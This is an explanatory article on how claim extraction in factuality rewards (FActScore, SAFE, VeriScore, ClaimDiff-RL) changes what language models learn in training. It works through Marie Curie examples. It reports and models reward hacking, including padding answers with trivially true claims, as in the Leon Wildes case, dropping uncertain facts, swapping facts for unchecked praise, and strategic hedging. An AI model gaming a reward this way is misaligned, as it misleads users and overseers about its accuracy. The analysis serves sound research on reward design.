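# How Claim Extraction Choices Shape Factuality Rewards

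## From an answer to a reward: the steps and the arithmetic

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often state false things in fluent prose, which researchers call hallucination. One way to reduce hallucination is further training, in which the model writes answers, a program scores each answer for accuracy, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. That score is a factuality reward. For an answer of a paragraph or more, the usual methods compute the reward from claims, which are statements taken from the answer and checked one at a time. An extractor (a model or program) lists the claims. A verifier, usually another language model, then decides whether evidence such as Wikipedia articles or web search results supports each one, and the reward depends on how many claims are supported.

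The extractor's list of claims determines what the reward counts, so the same text can score differently under two extractors. A model in training will adapt to whichever score it receives.

### Why long answers need splitting

A training program can check a model's final number in a math problem against a stored solution, and it can check code by running it. A request for a biography has no single correct answer to check against, because many different texts would answer it well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that asking a language model to judge the whole answer does not solve the problem, because the judge is also prone to hallucinate.

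A single verdict would also discard most of the information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that biographies written by ChatGPT averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Some earlier evaluations required every piece to be right, so a text that was two-thirds correct scored zero, the same as one that was a tenth correct. Others added a "partial support" label, on which human judges tend to disagree.

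An invented answer to a question about Marie Curie shows the difficulty in small:

> Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. She is an inspiration to many.

The answer gives the wrong date for Curie's Chemistry prize, which she won in 1911, but its other checkable claims are correct. Marking the whole answer false would give it the same score as one that got her profession, birthplace and prizes all wrong. Marking each sentence true or false would still reject the correct claim about her Physics prize, because it shares a sentence with the wrong date.

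### The steps, and FActScore as their model

Turning an answer into a reward takes up to six operations. Some systems merge several of them into one instruction to a language model.

| Step | What happens | In the Curie answer |
|---|---|---|
| Select | The extractor keeps statements that evidence could confirm or refute | The last sentence drops out as an opinion |
| Split | It breaks what remains into claims | Two sentences yield four claims |
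| Add context | It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone | "She won" becomes "Marie Curie won" |
| Remove duplicates | It deletes claims that repeat others | Nothing to delete |
| Verify | The verifier compares each claim with evidence | The Chemistry claim fails |
| Combine | A formula turns the counts into one number | Three of four |

The four claims are that Curie was a physicist, that she was born in Warsaw in 1867, that she won the Physics prize in 1903, and that she won the Chemistry prize in 1910. Write T for the number of extracted claims and S for the number that the verifier finds supported. The share S/T is the factual precision of the answer, here 3/4. (Other splits of the same text are defensible and give other numbers.)

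This procedure is modeled on FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in May 2023. FActScore splits an answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen knowledge source supports, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answered. The definition rests on three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because this pair satisfies the assumptions fairly well. The assumption of equal weight matters most for extraction, because it makes a sentence's weight in the score depend on how many facts it is split into.

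FActScore has a human and an automatic version. In the human version, OpenAI's InstructGPT model generated a list of facts for each sentence, and annotators revised it, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other annotators, experienced in fact-checking, then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Facts were irrelevant if they had no bearing on the person, depended on an earlier error, or became duplicates once an earlier sentence was corrected. The automatic version keeps only the splitting and the checking, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, calls atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation.

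This simplification changes what the score penalises. The published percentages show that the human score kept irrelevant facts in its denominator. For ChatGPT, annotators marked 50.0% as supported, 27.5% as not supported and 8.3% as irrelevant, and the rest were refusals to answer. Dividing 50.0 by the sum of the three percentages gives 58.3, the published score. A true but irrelevant statement therefore lowered the human score. The automatic version has no label for irrelevance, so the same statement raises the score whenever Wikipedia supports it.

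Later systems restored some of the missing steps. SAFE (2024) rewrites claims to resolve vague references, then checks whether they are relevant. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims, using the neighbouring sentences as context. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the VeriScore paper's objection that SAFE's relevance check also discards many claims worth verifying.

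Min and colleagues built their score for evaluation, to compare many models cheaply. Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so the 6,500 biographies they scored automatically would have cost $26,000 to label by hand. When comparing models, errors on single facts do little harm as long as they cancel out over hundreds of biographies. One variant of the automatic score came within 0.4 percentage points of ChatGPT's overall human score, but scored 70.5 out of 100 at identifying individual unsupported facts. Such errors do more harm in a reward, because it attaches to one answer at a time.

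### From evaluation to training signal

Within months, researchers went from measuring factuality to training for it. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people, scored every biography with FActScore, and paired each person's biographies in every possible way. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the full set has at most 13,320 pairs, minus ties. In each pair, the higher-scoring biography became the preferred one. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model.

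Researchers call this offline training because the answers and their scores are stored before training begins. Standard DPO uses only which of the two answers scored higher, not by how much, so a pair scored 0.76 and 0.75 counts as much as a pair scored 1.0 and 0.2. Any extraction choice that reverses the order of the two scores therefore trains the model to prefer the other answer. Later researchers chose pairs more carefully. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used only the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sampled answers, and discarded the pair if the two differed too much in how well they followed the instruction. For their offline comparison, Chen and colleagues required a gap in precision of more than 0.1 and lengths within about 10% of each other. They added the length condition because the more accurate of two answers tends to be shorter, and DPO would otherwise teach the model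 to write shorter answers. In *Mask-DPO* (2025), the model learns only from the correct content of the preferred answer and the incorrect content of the rejected one.

Stored answers also become less like the model's current output as training changes it, a weakness that Amatya and colleagues note in the FLAME method. Online training avoids this by scoring answers as the model produces them and using the scores as rewards. Scoring was at first too slow for this, because the original VeriScore program needed about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running extraction, search and verification in parallel. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead replaces live search with a checklist of facts and a trained truthfulness model.

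Chen and colleagues use a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt and computes an advantage for each, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers about Curie, with factual precision as the only reward.

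| Answer | Precision | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with the Chemistry prize in 1910 | 3/4 | −0.0625 |
| The same with the date corrected to 1911 | 4/4 | +0.1875 |
| The same without the Chemistry prize | 3/3 | +0.1875 |
| The original with a wrong birth year as well | 2/4 | −0.3125 |

The average is 0.8125, so training pushes the original answer down although three quarters of it is right. If the other three answers had all scored 1/2, the original would have had an advantage of +0.1875 and training would have pushed it up. The direction of learning depends only on differences within the group. An extractor that is too strict by the same amount for every answer therefore does no damage, because the shift cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average. Extraction choices do damage when they favour one kind of answer over another.

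The two middle rows of the table show that correcting the date earns the same reward as leaving out the prize. A vaguer sentence, saying that Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry without giving the year, would also earn that reward. Most readers would not consider the three versions equally good.

### When one more claim pays

How a model can gain from such a reward follows from a short calculation. Take an answer with S supported claims out of T, and consider adding one more claim that has probability p of being found supported. The expected precision becomes (S + p)/(T + 1), and the change is

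(S + p)/(T + 1) − S/T = (Tp − S) / (T(T + 1)) = (p − S/T) / (T + 1).

The denominator is positive, so the sign depends only on the numerator. Adding a claim raises expected precision exactly when p exceeds the current precision, S/T. In the Curie answer, that threshold is 3/4. A claim with a 95% chance of support raises the expected score from 0.75 to 0.79, a claim with a 50% chance lowers it to 0.70, and a claim with a 75% chance leaves it unchanged.

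S is unknown while a model is writing an answer, but the rule also holds with the expected number of supported claims in its place, even if the claims tend to be right or wrong together. The probability p is the chance that the verifier accepts the claim, which differs from the chance that the claim is true whenever evidence is missing or the verifier errs.

The threshold for adding a claim depends on the answer's precision, so it is lowest where the model knows least. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had an average precision of 35% on biographies. For an answer at that level, adding a claim with a 40% chance of support raises the expected score, even though the claim is probably unsupported. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most widely documented people to 16% for the most obscure.

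A model that can rewrite the whole answer has a better option than guessing, which is to drop its least certain claims. The expected precision of an answer is the average probability that its claims are correct, so dropping any claim that is less certain than the average of the rest raises it. Repeating this leaves only the safest claim, because an average can't exceed its largest value. Chen and colleagues make the same point with an example: one correct fact and fifty correct facts both have perfect precision, but one is far easier to produce.

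In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) measure how much omission alone can achieve. They marked each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable according to the share of its claims that VeriScore found supported, then had GPT-5 rewrite the final answers without the content of the unreliable steps. Across 1,000 samples, the average VeriScore result rose from 67.79% to 79.80%. A separate check found that the original reasoning and answer fully supported 96% of the rewritten answers, so almost all of the gain came from removing and softening claims rather than from new knowledge. Part of the gain is built in, because they used VeriScore both to mark the steps and to grade the rewritten answers. Their cut-off for a reliable step is also fixed, whereas the cut-off implied by a reward of S/T rises as the answer improves.

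A model has easier ways to drop doubtful claims than judging each one. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were markedly less accurate than early ones in all three systems they studied, so stopping sooner raises precision. Whether that is a fault depends on the case. Lin and colleagues describe a request for a biography of Marianne McAndrew, about whom their model knew little. After standard training, the model wrote a detailed text with many errors, and after their factuality training it wrote a shorter one. Few readers would miss the invented details. But precision gives the same credit for leaving out a true and important claim that the model was only fairly sure of.

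The rule also rewards adding safe claims. Suppose the Curie answer keeps its wrong date and gains four claims that nobody would dispute, such as that Warsaw is in Poland. Its precision rises from 3/4 to 7/8. With sixteen such claims, it reaches 19/20. Padding can never bring the score to 1, as deleting the error would, but it works even when the model cannot identify which claim is false.

Chen and colleagues saw this behaviour in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both precision and the number of supported claims. It left out uncertain details of his career and replaced them with statements that any verifier would accept.

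## Choosing which statements to check

Only the statements selected for checking can affect the reward. Published systems check every statement, only verifiable claims (those that evidence could confirm or refute), or only claims relevant to the question.

The Curie answer ends with "She is an inspiration to many", and its score depends on whether the extractor keeps that sentence. FActScore splits every sentence into claims, so the praise becomes a fifth claim. If the verifier finds no evidence for it, the answer scores 3/5. A verifier with web search might find an article that calls Curie an inspiration, and then the answer scores 4/5. An extractor that keeps only verifiable claims drops the sentence, and the same answer scores 3/4.

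The choice matters little for the biographies on which Min and colleagues tested FActScore, because a biography consists mostly of facts. It matters more for explanations and advice. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of an answer that compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape. If the extractor treats this simile as a claim, no source can confirm it, so a vivid explanation scores lower than a dry one with the same facts.

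### SAFE: split, revise, check relevance

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to extend FActScore beyond biographies. Song and colleagues describe it as having three steps. First, a language model splits each sentence into claims, using FActScore's prompt with a short task description added. It then rewrites each claim to replace pronouns and other vague references. FActScore doesn't need this step because it compares every claim with one known Wikipedia article, but SAFE uses Google Search, so each claim has to make clear who or what it is about. Finally, the model decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check. Wei and colleagues justify this step with an invented example in which a model is asked about the Eiffel Tower and adds that the Nile is in Egypt.

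SAFE has no separate rule for opinions, and its first step still lists subjective remarks and private anecdotes, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV". The relevance check may catch some of them, but praise of Curie is relevant to a question about Curie. The extra steps also take time. Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4.

Song and colleagues mainly object that the relevance check discards good claims. They applied SAFE's extraction to five texts and read the claims the check removed, which were 11% of 211, or about 24. Of these, 58%, or about 14, were relevant and should have been kept. For example, one text answered a question about how castles looked when fully furnished, and its author recommended Castello Maniace in Sicily as especially beautiful. The check removed the claim that the castle was built from 1232 to 1239. The other removals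 were tautologies or statements that made no claim. None was a digression like the sentence about the Nile, and Song and colleagues report that no model in their experiments digressed in that way.

Five texts are a small sample, but a later audit of a different relevance filter found a similar weakness. Amatya and colleagues added a filter to VeriScore, and two of them labelled 300 claims by hand. The filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

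A relevance rule must also specify whether the claims it filters out still count in the denominator. Suppose the Curie answer gains the true but unneeded claim that Warsaw is in Poland. With no filter, the score rises from 3/4 to 4/5. If the filter removes the claim from both counts, the score stays at 3/4 and padding has no effect. If the claim loses its credit but stays in the total, the score falls to 3/5 and padding is penalized. The averages that Amatya and colleagues published fit this stricter version. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions, filtering reduced the untrained model's supported claims from 19.9 to 15.9 per answer. Its precision fell in almost the same proportion, from 0.618 to 0.491, as expected if the filtered claims stayed in the total.

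Their filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, and it changed the models' ranking. Among the five models that answer at length, including the untrained one, the model trained with the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had the highest precision on Alpaca-Fact before filtering and tied for the lowest afterwards. On biographies it moved from third place to first. Most of the gaps between these models are not statistically significant. Amatya and colleagues also treat the drops as upper bounds, because the filter removes so many relevant claims. Even so, the choice of rule affected the scores more than the choice of training method did.

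### VeriScore: verifiable claims only

VeriScore instead selects claims by verifiability. In Song and colleagues' working definition, a verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with the details of time, place and identity needed to specify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" describes an event, and "Westborough is a town in Worcester" describes a state. Song and colleagues say that a formal definition remains difficult. The extractor ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinion. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of the method, keeps the definition and adds that reliable outside sources should be able to settle the claim.

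The extractor works through an answer one sentence at a time. It receives the marked sentence along with up to three sentences before it and up to one after it. This input starts with the question if the text answers one, or with the paragraph's opening sentence if there is no question and the paragraph has more than five sentences. The extractor lists claims from the marked sentence only and uses the neighbouring text to fill in names, dates and places. In the Curie answer, it receives "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" along with the first sentence, so it can immediately replace "She" with "Marie Curie". For the final sentence, it reports that there is no verifiable claim.

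This single step replaces SAFE's splitting and revision. It has no counterpart to the relevance check, so a true digression earns full credit.

The number of extracted claims depends heavily on the kind of text. Song and colleagues extracted claims from GPT-4's responses to 200 prompts for each kind of text and calculated the number of claims per sentence.

| Kind of text | Verifiable claims per sentence |
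|---|---|
| Creative stories | 0.03 |
| Responses to ChatGPT users' prompts | 0.92 |
| Explanations for laypeople | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |

FActScore counts 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, about twice VeriScore's figure. Part of that gap comes from the different models and from VeriScore's larger claims, so it does not measure the effect of selection alone. The figure for stories is easier to interpret. Stories average 34 sentences but yield only about one claim each, and an answer with one claim can only have a precision of 0 or 1.

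Human raters strongly preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's. Three raters compared the two on 120 texts, and in 360 choices they favoured SAFE only 26 times, usually with hesitation. However, to save time and money, Song and colleagues ran only SAFE's splitting and revision steps, so the raters saw its lists before the relevance check. They also asked the raters to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is the goal VeriScore was designed for. The study therefore shows that VeriScore's extractor follows its own rule well, but it didn't test whether that rule is the right one for a reward.

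Song and colleagues also ranked 16 models on six kinds of prompt, and the order varied between them. GPT-4o came first on average, but on the prompts from ChatGPT users it scored 51.5, while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a much smaller open model, scored 54.8. On biographies, GPT-4o scored 56.7 and Mistral scored 30.0. These rankings compare kinds of text under one selection rule, and the score also rewards the number of supported claims, so they don't show how the order would change under another rule. Amatya and colleagues came closer to testing this when they applied their filter to a fixed set of answers.

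### How content leaves the count

Content can go unchecked for three reasons, and a model in training can use each of them differently.

Some content can't be checked against public evidence. This includes praise, advice, similes, and the statement about the grandfather's television, which is a matter of fact but not one that a search engine can verify. Extractors disagree on borderline cases. For example, "Curie is widely admired" could be treated as an opinion or as a checkable statement about her reputation. Extractors also sometimes extract things that aren't claims. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, both annotators judged that this had happened with 24 of the 300 extracted claims.

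Systems differ in how they treat other content that asserts something but is too vague or ambiguous to check. VeriScore's extractor kept a claim that a systematic review of sex differences in nicotine's effects appeared in a certain journal in 2019, without saying which review. Human annotators could not settle it. Many claims end up this way. Of 320 extracted claims that people checked against search results, 55% were supported, fewer than 3% were contradicted, and the rest were inconclusive. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported. Claimify, a later extractor, discards a sentence when the context cannot resolve its ambiguity, so a vague sentence that lowers the score under VeriScore has no effect under Claimify.

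The extractor can also miss claims. Amatya and colleagues ran the same scoring twice and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of the answers. Random misses like these add noise that a model can't adapt to, but it can adapt if the extractor consistently misses the same kinds of claims. Consistent misses are more likely to persist when one small extractor is used for every answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* uses a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters to extract claims throughout training, and nobody has measured whether its omissions follow a pattern.

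Limiting the number of extracted claims can leave part of a response unchecked. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) extracts at most four claims per sentence and ten in total. At FActScore's density of facts, a biography would reach the limit in its third sentence. If the extractor lists claims in order, everything after that goes unchecked, and errors are most frequent late in a biography. The limit saves computation in the paper's error-detection system, but in a reward it would let a model open with ten safe claims and then add false ones without penalty.

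### Why a filter becomes an incentive

Leaving out opinions is sensible in evaluation, because the tested models wrote their answers without adapting to the filter and should not lose points for a friendly closing remark. During training, however, a model can adapt to the filter by moving content from the checked part of its answer to the unchecked part.

Suppose the model replaces the sentence about the Chemistry prize with a remark that Curie's work in chemistry was remarkable. The table compares this version with the original and a corrected one, assuming the verifier finds no support for praise.

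| Version | Every statement checked | Only verifiable claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the Chemistry prize in 1910 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| Date corrected to 1911 | 4/5 | 4/4 |
| Chemistry prize replaced by praise | 3/5 | 3/3 |

If these three answers form a training group, checking every statement gives the correction an advantage of +0.133 and the other two −0.067 each. Checking only verifiable claims gives the correction and the praise +0.083 each, and the original −0.167. The filter therefore trains the model towards praise as strongly as towards the right date, even though the praise leaves out Curie's second Nobel Prize. Praise is also easier to write because the model doesn't need to know the date.

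Omitting the prize would earn the same score, but replacing it with praise also keeps the answer from getting shorter. A requirement that paired answers be of similar length, like the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, would therefore not catch the substitution.

Checking every statement removes this loophole, but answers that give advice or opinions would then contain many unsupported claims. Training would push the model to stop giving either.

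A relevance filter that removes almost nothing during evaluation can still be necessary in training, because training creates the digressions it is meant to catch. Song and colleagues dismissed the Nile example because no model they tested behaved that way. But when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded supported claims, their model did digress, as in its answer about Leon Wildes.

### Hedged claims

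Words such as "may" and "possibly" are harder to handle, because honest writers need them. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) includes the extraction prompt for a VeriScore reward. The prompt excludes opinions, advice, instructions and undocumented speculation. For hedged language, it tells the extractor to take the underlying factual association as a claim if documentation, community consensus or reputable user reports support it.

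Read literally, this rule makes hedging free insurance. A hedged statement that turns out to be documented enters the count and earns credit, and one that turns out to be baseless drops out. Take an answer with S supported claims out of T and add a hedged guess that has probability p of being right. If it is right, precision becomes (S + 1)/(T + 1). If it is wrong, precision stays at S/T. The expected change is

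p × [(S + 1)/(T + 1) − S/T] = p(T − S) / (T(T + 1)),

which is never negative. A flat statement has to clear the threshold of S/T, whereas a hedged one helps at any p above zero as long as the answer contains at least one unsupported claim. For the Curie answer at 3/4, a guess with a 50% chance of being right lowers the expected score by 0.05 when stated flatly and raises it by 0.025 when hedged.

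This argument rests on the prompt's wording, and the extractor probably behaves less consistently in practice. It gets no search results, so it has to judge from memory whether documentation exists. The prompt also includes an instruction to extract claims exactly as stated, even if they look false. How often the extractor drops a hedged false claim is unknown. But Chen, Asai and colleagues used the same extraction rules in their final evaluation, so a model that learned to exploit those rules would look accurate there too.

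### ClaimDiff-RL's penalty for hedging

The most detailed countermeasure is in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to write long image captions. For each image, a judge (Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview) receives the image, the model's caption and a reference caption that Gemini wrote earlier. The judge lists the concrete differences between the two captions, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs, and checks each against the image. It uses the reference only to find details to check, because the reference may also be wrong. For each difference, it then records the type and severity of the error in any caption that got that detail wrong.

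The main version of the reward compares the two captions:

R = 1/2 − 1/2 × (E_A − E_B)/(W × D).

E_A and E_B are the weighted error totals of the model's caption and the reference, D is the number of differences, and W is the largest weight. Minor, medium and major errors have weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6. A reward above one half means the model's caption had fewer or milder errors than the reference.

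Two rules discourage hedging in captions. Under the judge's instructions, "red or orange" is an error if the picture clearly shows a red car, but a hedge is acceptable if the picture is ambiguous. A separate program counts hedging phrases from a fixed list, which includes "possibly", "appears", "roughly", "hard to tell" and alternatives of the form "X or Y". A caption may use one such phrase per 90 words without penalty. Each additional one multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to 61% of what it would have been.

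A single extra hedge can still raise the reward. Suppose there are four differences, the model's caption has one major error, and the reference has one medium error. The reward is 0.47. If the model hedges the doubtful detail and the judge overlooks the hedge, the reward rises to 0.60, or 0.54 after the penalty. The penalty discourages habitual hedging more than it discourages any single hedge, and it relies on the judge to catch individual cases.

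*ClaimDiff-RL* also gives captions a neutral reward instead of a perfect one when the judge finds nothing to compare. Otherwise, a short, noncommittal caption could win by offering no differences. Text rewards need a similar rule for answers without claims, and the choice of rule can determine the result. One model in the comparison by Amatya and colleagues had learned to answer in a few words, which rarely contained a claim. Its precision on Alpaca-Fact was 0.101 when answers without claims scored zero and 0.781 when they were left out.

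An ablation compared captions from models trained with and without the penalty. Hedging phrases fell from 1.75 per 100 words without the penalty to 0.89 with it, just under the free allowance of 1.11. Accuracy hardly changed. With the penalty, false details fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80.

This training result shows that a penalty can reduce hedging, but not that the reward caused the hedging, because the ablation compares two trained models and gives no hedging rate for the model before training. The rate is also measured with the same phrase list as the penalty, so a model that switched to other evasive wording would appear to have improved, a risk the paper acknowledges.

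### What is known about trained text models

No comparable ablation exists for a text model trained on extracted claims. The closest training result is qualitative. Chen, Asai and colleagues report, with example answers, that models trained on a VeriScore reward drifted towards high-level statements that are trivially true. Those statements still yield claims to check, so the result is evidence about easy claims more than about statements that go unchecked.

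Other work shows that models can learn to be vague when trained to. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims to be less specific, which raises accuracy on short factual questions, and then fine-tunes a model to do this by itself. The vagueness is intended to express uncertainty. In a constructed test in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), researchers added a reward for hedging to an otherwise correct reward. The model hedged far too much, but did so less when they grouped similar scores together. The experiment involved no claim extractor, so it shows only how readily a model follows such an incentive once it exists. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) includes no training test, but warns that making claims less specific could make a weak system look trustworthy, and asks researchers to report both precision and how much specificity remains.

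A fall in the number of claims per sentence or per word would be a direct sign that models are moving into unchecked phrasing. The available figures mostly show the opposite. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with FactAlign, a method that uses SAFE's scores and rewards the number of supported claims as well as precision. The model's answers became shorter, from 705 to 593 words on average, and denser, from 7.7 to 10.0 claims per 100 words, as would be expected from a method that rewards more claims.

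The first training stage of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues is a better test because it selects for precision alone. The model imitates whichever of ten sampled answers has the highest VeriScore precision. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, the average counts after this stage give 1.7 claims per sentence on Alpaca-Fact, up from 1.3 for the untrained model, and an unchanged 2.0 on biographies. Imitating the most precise answers therefore did not fill the text with unchecked sentences, at least in this one run. However, the stage also changed the format and length of the answers, and it applies far less pressure than long online training would. Averages could also fail to show that a model had replaced only its riskiest claims with praise. To detect that, researchers would have to compare answers to the same prompts before and after training and see what replaced the missing facts.

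## Choosing how large a claim should be

A selected sentence can become one claim or several. For example, "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910" can stay whole, be split into two claims with one prize each, or be split into four claims that separate each prize from its year. FActScore is designed to extract the smallest pieces, called atomic facts or atomic claims, while VeriScore keeps an event together with its date and place.

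With its closing opinion filtered out, the Curie answer has two sentences and one error, the date of the Chemistry prize. It scores 1/2 if each sentence counts as one claim, and 3/4 if the answer is split into the four claims used so far. Splitting it into the smallest reasonable claims gives seven: Curie was a physicist, she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won the Physics prize, she won it in 1903, she won the Chemistry prize, and she won it in 1910. Six of these are correct, so the score is 6/7.

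Suppose the model also writes this answer to the same question:

> Marie Curie was a physicist. She was born in Warsaw. She was born in 1869. She moved to Paris. She won a Nobel Prize.

The birth year is wrong. Each sentence states one fact and can't be split into smaller claims, so the answer scores 4/5 at every claim size.

| Claim size | Original answer | Short-sentence answer | Higher score |
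|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 1/2 = 0.50 | 4/5 = 0.80 | Short-sentence |
| One event or state per claim | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 | Short-sentence |
| Minimal claims | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/5 = 0.80 | Original |

DPO would train the model towards the original answer if claims are minimal and towards the short-sentence answer if they are larger. In online training with only these two answers in the group, the original has an advantage of −0.15 under whole sentences and +0.03 under minimal claims. A minimum gap of 0.1, like the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues required for their offline pairs, would keep this pair only under whole sentences. Their online reward uses S/(1 + T) instead of S/T, so, as Amatya and colleagues point out, it is also higher for answers with more claims at equal precision.

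### What a model can gain at each size

When claims are large, a model can raise its score by changing its style. If it rewrites the original answer as seven one-fact sentences, a sentence-level score rises from 1/2 to 6/7, although the facts, including the wrong Chemistry date, are the same. Scoring minimal claims gives 6/7 for both versions.

When claims are large, the score also depends on where the errors are. If two of eight facts are wrong, checking them one by one gives a score of 6/8. Checking them in pairs gives 3/4 if both errors are in the same claim and 2/4 if they aren't. A second error in a claim doesn't lower the score further, so a model scores best by putting its doubtful details together.

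Claim size also changes whether a doubtful detail is worth including at all. Suppose a claim has probability p of being supported, and the model considers adding a date that has probability q of being right if the rest of the claim is. If the extractor keeps the date inside the claim, the chance of support falls from p to pq and T stays the same. Expected precision changes by

−p(1 − q)/T,

which is never positive. If the extractor makes the date a claim of its own, the usual threshold of S/T applies.

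Suppose an answer has 7 supported claims out of 20, which is about the precision of an untrained small model on biographies. One of those supported claims is certain to be right, and the model could add a date to it that has a 60% chance of being right. Counting the date as a separate claim raises expected precision from 0.350 to 0.362, but counting it as part of the larger claim lowers expected precision to 0.330. Large claims therefore push every model towards leaving out uncertain details, while small claims push a low-precision model towards guessing them.

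### The same biographies under different extractors

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how much the extractor alone can change a score. They used several methods to extract claims from the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models, which Min and colleagues had released. They then computed FActScore for each set of claims with the same Llama-based verifier.

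Most of their extractors prompt GPT-3.5 with an instruction and some worked examples. One uses FActScore's prompt, and another uses the prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims. A third adds a grammatical analysis of the sentence to the prompt. For their own method, Wanner and colleagues rewrote FActScore's 21 worked examples by hand so that each claim states one property of one thing or one relation between two things, following Bertrand Russell's idea of atomic facts. The parser-based extractor instead uses a program called PredPatt to cut fragments out of the sentence's grammatical structure, and uses GPT-3.5 only to turn them into fluent sentences.

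| Extractor | Claims per biography | FActScore | Faithful claims | DecompScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 33.0 | 98.1% | 20.0 |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8 | 93.9% | 27.1 |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3 | 97.2% | 31.7 |
| FActScore examples, other instruction | 32.9 | 34.9 | 97.2% | 32.1 |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3 | 96.5% | 33.4 |
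| Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 33.0 | 96.0% | 42.3 |
| Parser-based | 33.2 | 24.1 | 86.0% | 29.2 |

The worked examples influenced claim size more than the instruction did. Two extractors that shared FActScore's examples but had different instructions produced almost the same number of claims, while rewriting the examples added about eleven per biography. Even the Russell-style extractor did not produce the smallest possible claims. Given a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death on April 29, 1980, no method separated the day, month and year, and none produced the bare claim that he had died.

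Among the prompted extractors, the average score hardly depends on claim size. The Russell-style extractor produces more than twice as many claims as the WiCE prompt, yet both give an average of 33.0. Across all the prompts, the average varies by only 2.3 points. Scores for single models vary more, by up to 6 points for Alpaca 13B, but the ranking of the 12 models is almost the same under every prompt. GPT-4 always comes first, 2.6 to 4.0 points ahead of ChatGPT. InstructGPT scores slightly above Alpaca 65B under the WiCE prompt but 3 to 4 points below it under the others. This exception may be due to the length penalty in this version of FActScore, because Alpaca's biographies are short, with about eleven claims each under WiCE.

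The parser-based extractor changed the result much more. It put ChatGPT at 36.8, Alpaca 65B at 36.5 and GPT-4 at 35.6, so GPT-4, which led under every prompt, came third. The difference is due to the quality of the claims and not their size, because this extractor produces about as many claims as FActScore's prompt but scores 11 points lower. For example, it extracted "Rights are civil" from a mention of "civil rights", and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's degrees.

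Wanner and colleagues introduced DecompScore to measure this kind of failure. It reuses the FActScore procedure but gives the verifier the original sentence instead of Wikipedia. A claim passes if the sentence supports it, whether or not it is true. DecompScore is the average number of passing claims per biography. Wanner and colleagues prefer the extractor with the highest score, particularly when reading its claims confirms that they are small and cover the text.

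Preferring a higher DecompScore assumes that smaller claims are better. The WiCE prompt has the highest share of faithful claims and the lowest DecompScore, because it splits the least. An extractor could also raise its DecompScore by repeating itself. Wanner and colleagues noticed that claims from FActScore's prompt often restate an earlier claim with one more detail, and each restatement counts again. The share of faithful claims is a safer guide to whether an extractor distorts the text, although it doesn't show what the extractor left out.

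Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting unfaithful claims before scoring, so that a model doesn't lose points for something it never wrote. When they did this, averages for the prompted extractors rose to between 35.6 and 38.0, and the parser-based average rose to 27.6. Under the parser-based extractor, GPT-4 moved back above Alpaca 65B but still scored below ChatGPT (43.8 against 45.1).

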